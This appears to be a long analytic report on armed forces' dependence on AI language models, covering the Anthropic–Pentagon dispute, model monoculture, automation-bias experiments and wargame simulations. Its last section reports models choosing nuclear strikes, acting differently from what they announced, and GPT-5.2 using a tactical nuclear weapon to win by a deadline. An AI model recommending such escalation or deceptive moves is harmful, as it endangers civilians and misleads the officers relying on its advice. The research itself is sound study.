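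There is some evidence that Claude has refused requests. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude declined some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The article names the wrong judge as the author of the majority opinion, so its account warrants some caution. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic's work with the government to resolve them.

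A refusal is at least obvious, and the officer can ask another tool or a colleague. Training that biased the model's answers without anyone noticing would be worse. This could happen with any company's model, including one whose contract allows every lawful use. As with data poisoning, ordinary testing might miss it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain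 risk and complained that its terms forbid weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which is critical of the company, writes that Anthropic had permitted such work.

### Replacing a model during a war

Hegseth's deadline for removing Claude passed in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the work said that Claude had still been in use a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company,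 BBC told*). Claude may have kept running alongside its replacements, or one of these accounts may be wrong.

The whole process took more than seven months, far longer than the 38-day campaign against Iran. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". If a force lost its only model without warning on the first day of a similar war, it might fight most of the war before it had a full replacement.

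Seven months is probably longer than an emergency replacement would take, though, because the Pentagon had allowed itself to keep using Claude in the meantime. There is also no public evidence that any operation suffered. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But Palantir is a contractor whose own platform had contained Claude, as Belfiore (2026) also notes in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. The company therefore has good reason to present language models as interchangeable.

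The dispute is an imperfect example of a supplier withdrawing a tool, because the customer ended the arrangement. The day before Trump's order, Amodei promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider if it dropped Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

Governments can interrupt supply in other ways too. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them, as Masnick (2026) reported on the website Techdirt. An ally that plans around American models therefore depends on the US government's decisions as well as on the company's willingness to supply them.

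### What a rival can learn from a public model

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum (2026) argues that rivals can gain a great deal without breaking into any military network. They can use distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Because this requires only the teacher's outputs, developers can copy much of a closed model's behaviour by asking it many questions. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

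Elbaum illustrates how cheap distillation can be with a Stanford project that spent $600 to achieve results similar to those of Meta's Llama model, which had cost $82,000 to train. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford researchers started with Llama itself and paid only for the further training. Still, a rival that already has a decent model of its own is in much the same position.

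Elbaum mainly worries that the United States will lose its lead. A rival might also try to predict the advice a model gives its opponent, and it may not need its own copy of the model to do so. It could put a crisis to the public version a few hundred times and see which option comes up most. A private copy would let the rival do this secretly, because the company could not see which crises it was rehearsing.

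But the public model is only one ingredient of a military system. Claude Gov differed from the commercial version in its training or safeguards, and a model inside Maven also works with classified reports and with instructions that outsiders have not seen. An invented example gives a feel for how much this matters. Suppose that a commander has four options and that the public model recommends the same one in 80 per cent of trials. In half of all real cases, private data and instructions make no difference. In the other half, they make the military system equally likely to recommend any of the four. A rival who bets on the public model's favourite will guess the advice correctly

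0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 53 per cent of the time.

If the commander follows the advice in 60 per cent of cases and otherwise picks one of the four options at random, the rival guesses the actual decision 42 per cent of the time. If private material matters in four cases out of five, this falls to 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a blind guess. A competent intelligence service would already do better than a blind guess, because it has read its opponent's doctrine and studied its commanders.

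A public model is probably more useful for finding general weaknesses, such as a kind of forged document that it tends to classify as genuine. These weaknesses may carry over to the military version, but nobody appears to have shown publicly how often they do.

Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside the AI companies, get exclusive use of important new models for a period before their public release, and keep refining those models on fresh data from the theatre of war. Elbaum proposes these steps to preserve the American lead, but they would also make the military versions harder to predict by studying the public ones. The drawback of refining models on wartime data is that an enemy can shape those data.

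### Five reviewers and one model

Suppose five officers check each proposed target, and each wrongly approves 10 per cent of the false ones. If their errors are independent, all five will approve only one in 100,000 false targets (0.1⁵).

Now suppose that all five rely on the same model, and that it misleads all of them about 8 per cent of false targets. On the rest, each officer errs independently about 2.2 per cent of the time, which keeps the individual error rate at 10 per cent. All five approve the 8 per cent on which the model misleads them and almost no others, because their independent errors almost never coincide. Adding four officers has therefore reduced the error rate only from 10 per cent to 8, even though a record of five approvals looks very reassuring.

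The same thing happens with estimates, such as the number of missiles an enemy has left. If *n* people make equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The five officers' errors have a correlation of about 0.78. At that level, five estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.3.

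Brittain-Hale and Soldaat made the military version of this argument in The Defence Horizon Journal in November 2026. They think shared AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking an armed force needs to recognise novelty, deception and strategic surprise, because people are able to notice what others have missed only if they think differently. They expect monoculture to reinforce automation bias. In their example, an officer who examined the evidence before looking at the model's answer might escape its blind spot, but one who habitually defers to the model would not. They recommend exercises that train officers to challenge the model's reasoning, and fallback procedures that work without it.

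Their argument is theoretical, and human staffs are hardly independent of one another. Officers attend the same academies, read the same doctrine and know what their general wants to hear. A proper test would compare how strongly staffs' errors correlate with and without a shared model, but armed forces do not seem to have published one. A shared model can also be corrected at every headquarters at once, whereas retraining a generation of officers may take years.

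Reliance on the same few models is nevertheless more plausibly a strategic vulnerability than most of the other risks in this debate, because it can make a minor error widespread. It matters most between allies. If two governments consult each other before a strike and both have asked the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than they think.

### Several suppliers, or a local copy

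Commercial suppliers remain attractive because their products are good. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" three days before banning it. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, although much of that difference came from restrictions on the government's tools rather than from the models. Companies can also spread the cost of development over millions of civilian customers. A defence ministry that built its own model would have more control over it, but the model would probably be worse.

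The Pentagon's answer is to use several suppliers. Michael called sole reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, since any company can fall behind. He also reported that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he was defending the ban and so was not a neutral judge. A second supplier is useful in an emergency only if its model is already installed, tested and familiar to the staff. Adding language models also doesn't reduce dependence on Palantir's platform.

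Another option is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical settings that make it work. A force can run its own copy indefinitely. But a rival can download the same settings and search them for weaknesses, so the force becomes less dependent on its supplier but more exposed to the enemy. A closed model on a classified network may be a reasonable compromise. If Anthropic's evidence is right, the supplier cannot reach such a copy, and the force mainly needs a contract that lets it keep using it until the end of a war.

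Using several models can also reduce monoculture if staffs check one against another. In the example of the five officers, suppose some of them switch to a second model that also has blind spots covering 8 per cent of false targets. If the models' blind spots are independent, all five officers approve about 0.6 per cent of false targets instead of 8. If the models share half of their blind spots, the figure is about 4 per cent. Some overlap is likely, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and a distilled model can inherit its teacher's mistakes. A second model also does not help if the data are wrong. Any model that relied on the database listing the school in Minab as a military building would have repeated that error.

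## Do officers and analysts defer to the machine?

An error by a decision-support tool has no military effect until somebody acts on it. Most versions of the vulnerability claim assume that people will, because of automation bias (undue trust in a machine). Researchers have tested this assumption on cadets, serving soldiers and thousands of civilians. On the whole, the military participants were hard to mislead, and some trusted the machine less than they trusted a colleague. But the experiments were short, and real users may work with the same tool for months.

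### What distrust costs

People who reject a tool's mistakes usually reject some of its correct answers too. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and its user catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct answers. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one gives the right one, the accuracy of person and tool together is

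0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*c*

The first term covers the correct answers that the user leaves alone, and the second covers the errors that the user puts right.

| User | *c* | *w* | Accuracy | Tool errors that get through, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Doubts selectively | 0.5 | 0.02 | 93.2% | 5% |
| Doubts too much | 0.5 | 0.1 | 86% | 5% |

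The third user catches half of the tool's errors but is still less accurate than someone who never checks, because the tool gives nine correct answers for every error and the user wrongly overrides too many of them. Checking improves accuracy only if *w* is less than a ninth of *c*. The more accurate the tool is, the harder it is to improve on its answers by checking them. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, *w* would have to be less than a ninety-ninth of *c*.

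The right amount of doubt can also change suddenly. In the earlier missile-launcher example, decoys cut the share of correct alerts from 83 per cent to 39 per cent. At that level, even a user who rejects alerts at random is right more often than one who accepts them all.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. If hitting a wrong target is at least twice as bad as missing a real one, the third user does less harm than the user who accepts everything. The case for doubt is much stronger when a false report could start a war, although ignoring a true warning of an attack could be just as disastrous.

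### The nine-country baseline

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from pictures whether military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds.

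In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained in some rounds and as still in training in others. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

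Confidence also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

Switching is a rough measure of automation bias because it includes both dropping a wrong answer on good advice and dropping a right answer on bad advice. A separate breakdown shows that, among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in about half of the relevant switches, while those with a lot did so in nearly 70 per cent. Knowing about AI therefore seems to help people judge which advice to take.

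Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the military in this sort of identification task, because fairly junior personnel would do it and would have no special advantage at it.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, in May 2025. It compares their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures errors only in rounds where participants received AI advice and could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

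The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both figures seem low partly because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

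Sensibly, the cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The matched sample of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

The results on algorithm aversion, the opposite error, are much less clear. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that it is far more common than automation bias. But they count a round as aversion whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch, and the totals suggest that this includes people whose first answer was already right. The cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so many of them probably had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot fully separate distrust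 of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment provides useful evidence about how often people are misled by a tool's errors, but very little about *w* in the formula.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove the link. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model a person's background in AI had no significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets made only 20 such errors, which may have been too few to detect an effect.

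Other differences could explain part of the result. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task. The public sample got 52 per cent of practice rounds right, close to the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees the result as evidence that training could reduce automation bias. But he says in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants and mid-career officers, who do much of the work with these tools, have not taken the test.

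### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses to select targets. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They wanted to compare how people treat intelligence about a target when it comes from AI and when it comes from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

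*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not give the size of these effects, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

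The sample is large and made up of the right kind of people, so this is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to machines more than to one another. It is weaker evidence that they check recommendations enough. A group that approves 80 of 100 strikes recommended by a human officer and 70 of 100 recommended by a machine is averse to AI by this measure, but it may still be approving far too many of both. The extra caution about AI may also have been justified, because an officer can ask a colleague how they know something, which is harder to do with software.

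### The same army in Gaza

The findings are hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli intelligence officers who told journalists they spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes one officer who felt they added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". Israel disputes the officers' account.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also write that the reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

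The survey and the officers' account could both be right, because people in the experiment decided individually whether to trust the system, while in Gaza, if the officers are right, the army had already decided for them. A soldier who is sceptical in a survey can still approve a name in 20 seconds if the rules allow it and there are more names to review. Kahn and colleagues similarly say that procedures that call for more trust in a tool than it deserves could do harm even if no individual operator is biased. If so, experiments on individuals can miss the most important decision, which is the commander's decision about how far all staff should trust the tool.

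Distrust also does little to limit the number of strikes if the tool generates enough targets. Shereshevsky considers this a more serious problem than automation bias, though his argument is theoretical. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the first group but, because they distrust the machine, only half of the second. They would approve 90 strikes a year without the system and more than 9,000 with it. If one approved strike in ten is a mistake in both cases, the number of mistakes rises from 9 to about 900.

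### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 video clips, played the part of a gunner protecting a patrol, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached. The rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels, imitating those of a vision model, that correctly or incorrectly identified what was on the screen, such as a rifle or a camera.

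The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. But the cadets could have used help. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, which is the kind of mistake a correct label should prevent.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that some would be inaccurate. The cadets may also have trusted their own eyes. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. We can also learn little from it about tools that summarise thousands of documents, because a commander cannot check such a summary just by looking at the screen.

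### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied people much closer to strategic decisions. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. In this type of experiment, researchers describe an option by several features, vary the features at random, and use people's ratings to estimate how much each feature matters.

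Here the option was a new AI technology that the army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. It varied in nine ways, including its purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. These were the main effects:

- The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest.
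- Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision.
- Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with a person.
- International regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation.

Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. Average trust was mostly around 0.6 or 0.65, slightly above the midpoint, so these officers were cautious about AI but not hostile to it. One of them wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken literally, that attitude is likely to lead to algorithm aversion, because no evidence could persuade the officer to trust AI fully.

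This experiment measures trust, not performance. Officers may still carefully check the output of a tool they rate highly, or approve the output of one they rate poorly when they are tired. They also knew in advance how many civilians the technology would kill, which no commander knows when deciding whether to act on a recommendation. Many of the imagined technologies carried out strikes or relayed messages, so the results reflect which military uses of AI officers would endorse more than how they would handle strategic advice from a computer.

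### Whether the results carry over to war

Answering a survey about aircraft is very different from making decisions in the tenth week of a campaign. The cadets at West Point took a median of 12 minutes, and Lushenko notes that his survey does not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis.

Routine use is probably the most important thing missing from these tests. In the aircraft test, participants received wrong advice four or five times in a few minutes. An analyst who checks 100 labels a day from a tool that makes one error in 1,000 would see an error about once every ten days, so accepting every label would be correct on most days. Users may be less likely to notice failures in a more reliable tool. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very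 accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Familiarity can also reduce trust. Lushenko cites research showing that high initial trust in AI declines as people see it make errors. This depends on people finding out about the errors. A supply officer usually will when the wrong parts arrive, but an analyst who labels buildings for a strike hundreds of miles away may never learn that a label was wrong.

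Many critics worry about time pressure. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, some warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its output (Oliverio, 2026). Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. The nine-country survey provides a little evidence that time pressure increases deference. Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, but these rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

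Stress can also lead people to reject a machine's output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the human-factors researcher Myke Cohen instead cites the incident as an example of trusting a system too much. The US Navy's inquiry supports the first reading. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

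The experiments also leave out two ways a tool can mislead people who distrust it. The first is an error of omission, in which the tool fails to flag something and the user therefore does not look. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The second, Talbert's triage trap, is similar, because users cannot reject a recommendation to leave out a target they have never seen.

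The second is an error whose source is hidden. Participants in all of these experiments knew or could see that the advice came from AI. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had helped write the intelligence report, so any distrust they had of chatbots could not help them until somebody asked where the report came from.

An army could measure its own users' *c* and *w* by slipping recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong into their ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether security staff notice them. The army would have to remove false targets before anyone fired at them, and staff might resent the test, but a few months of it would reveal more than another survey. Realistic, long-running studies are expensive and, according to Small Wars Journal, often lag far behind the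 technology. The force may be using a different model by the time a study is finished.

### Explanations

Many designers hope that users will make better decisions if the software explains its recommendations. The Israeli study gives this some support. According to its abstract, explanations reduced algorithmic aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. But if people start to treat intelligence from AI like intelligence from humans, they may have become better at judging it or merely more comfortable with it.

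The formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose an explanation reassures a user who doubts too much, so that *w* falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and *c* from 0.5 to 0.1. Accuracy rises from 86 per cent to 89.2, but the errors that get through also rise, from 5 per cent of all answers to 9 per cent, and accuracy is still slightly lower than if the user had accepted everything. An army that measured only accuracy, or asked its staff whether they liked the explanations, would probably keep them.

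Research outside the military gives reason to worry that officers and analysts will rely too much on AI. Small Wars Journal reports substantial evidence that transparent design can increase trust without improving decisions. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) found mixed results on whether explanations prevent over-reliance, although most of the studies it reviewed recommend them. Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

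Even a plain confidence score can be hard to interpret. Cohen gives the example of a system that is "90% confident". An airport security officer might find this too low to let a bag through, while a clinician might find it implausibly high for a diagnosis. Either might interpret the number differently if they had a hundred more cases to review that morning.

According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Talbert's proposal to hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion fits this research. In the aircraft experiments, too, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so the results may underestimate automation bias on an ordinary targeting screen, where the software's suggestion usually comes first.

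### Training

Many users of the Pentagon's chatbot portal probably have some experience of AI but know little about how it fails. In the nine-country survey, such people were the most likely to follow AI advice. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters slightly worse by making them more confident in using AI before they can judge its advice. But the rate in the survey was only five percentage points higher than among the least experienced people, and it included people who changed their answers after good advice as well as bad.

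Just warning people that the software makes mistakes may not help either. The Australian cadets had heard this warning, and they seem to have ignored the correct labels as well as the incorrect ones. Users need to learn which mistakes a particular tool makes and under what conditions, by practising on cases where it is sometimes wrong and finding out afterwards whether they were right to overrule it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little practice of this kind.

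## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

If officers defer to a language model, the consequences depend on what it recommends. Armed forces do not seem to publish the advice their models give in real crises, so researchers test models in simulated ones. The models often escalate, and in one set of games they crossed the nuclear threshold almost every time. But the results vary so much with the model, the wording and the rules of the game that nobody can yet say how often a model would recommend escalation to real military staff.

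### How a simulation works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical simulation. One language model plays eight invented countries, which are named after colours and each have their own history, goals and armed forces. The game starts with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral scenario with no attack.

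Each turn represents a day. A program sends every country a summary of events and a menu of 27 actions, which range from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The model writes private reasoning, then picks up to three actions for that country and any messages to send. A second language model works out the consequences, which go into the next day's summary. The game stops after 14 days.

The researchers then sort actions into six levels of severity and give level *x* an escalation score of 2ˣ − 4. A peaceful gesture scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country that offers peace talks, parades its army and bombs a neighbour on the same day scores −2 + 4 + 28 = 30. The day's result is the average of the eight countries' scores. The researchers don't show the model any of these numbers.

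The scale reflects the researchers' judgment of how much worse each step is. One nuclear strike adds the same amount to the score as 15 acts of posturing, so a single strike can raise an average sharply.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same opening can lead to peace in one game and war in the next. Rivera and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. Ten games are enough for a rough comparison of averages, but not to rule out rare disasters. If each game had a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear strike, ten games would still include no strike 35 per cent of the time.

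### The first results

Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old. All escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. An unfinished version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them 7 per cent of the time and ended its argument for one strike with "We have it! Let's use it."

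Even in the neutral scenario, countries had conflicting goals, because some had instructions to overturn the existing order and others to defend it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study enough games without conflicting goals.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with people. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a stand-off near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. Halfway through, an American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis.

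GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did. The number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways. In the first half of the simulation, they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

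The human teams were often aggressive too. Those that chose aggressive actions in the first half did so again in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for teams simulated by the models. After a de-escalatory first half, 65 per cent of human teams turned aggressive, against 73 to 86 per cent of simulated teams, though the margins of error overlap or touch. The study is better read as showing that models are somewhat more aggressive than experts in some respects, although later papers have cited it without those qualifications.

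The simulated team discussions were poor. The players rarely disagreed with one another, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths".

### Turning escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and changed two things.

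Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 near zero.

The prompt also affected escalation. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Changing what the model had to write about before acting worked better. Asking for a strategy that balanced the country's objectives against unintended reactions cut the score by 28 per cent, and asking for thoughts on de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, the model launched no nuclear attacks in ten games, compared with about six under the original prompt.

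The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, whichever setting or prompt Elbaum and Panter used. But the final day's score was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 6.7 with the lowest temperature, compared with 11.1 originally.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports only the claim that users can easily reduce the escalation of one small model, Mistral, in one scenario. They considered Mistral a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than Rivera's models had. Yet its original escalation score was lower than the 9.8 that Rivera and colleagues recorded for GPT-4 in the neutral scenario, and less than a third of GPT-3.5's.

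They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in would have looked like a success. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a few careless or hawkish words from a staff officer might raise it.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested much newer models. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

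The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. On every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides move at once. The models choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gives each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but shows the models only the descriptions.

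The side that chooses the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Once a side's action involves nuclear weapons, even as a signal, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program simulates an accident by replacing the action with one that is one to three steps higher. The opponent cannot tell that the escalation was unintended.

In nine games the only limit was 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win.

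| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

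At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, such as a strike on a military target, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

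When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it went further once nuclear weapons were involved. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models. Adding a deadline changed its behavior more than any other model's, raising its median peak on Payne's scale from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). In one game, two states competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whichever held more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

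No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. Nuclear weapons also seldom made an opponent back down. After one side took nuclear action at the tactical level or above, the other de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text of Payne's paper, and 14 per cent according to its appendix.

### What Payne's rules rewarded

Payne's scoring explains much of this. A side gained territory by choosing a higher option than its opponent, so a side that made a concession could only lose territory unless its opponent conceded more. The score did not count deaths, and the game declared mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side could destroy its enemy's cities and win.

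A deadline strengthens the incentive to escalate. While more turns remain, restraint may encourage the opponent to do the same, but on the last turn it has no such benefit. Game theorists have long expected players to stop cooperating at the known end of a repeated game, and GPT-5.2 may have done little more than find a winning strategy. That would still be worrying in an adviser, since real crises contain artificial deadlines.

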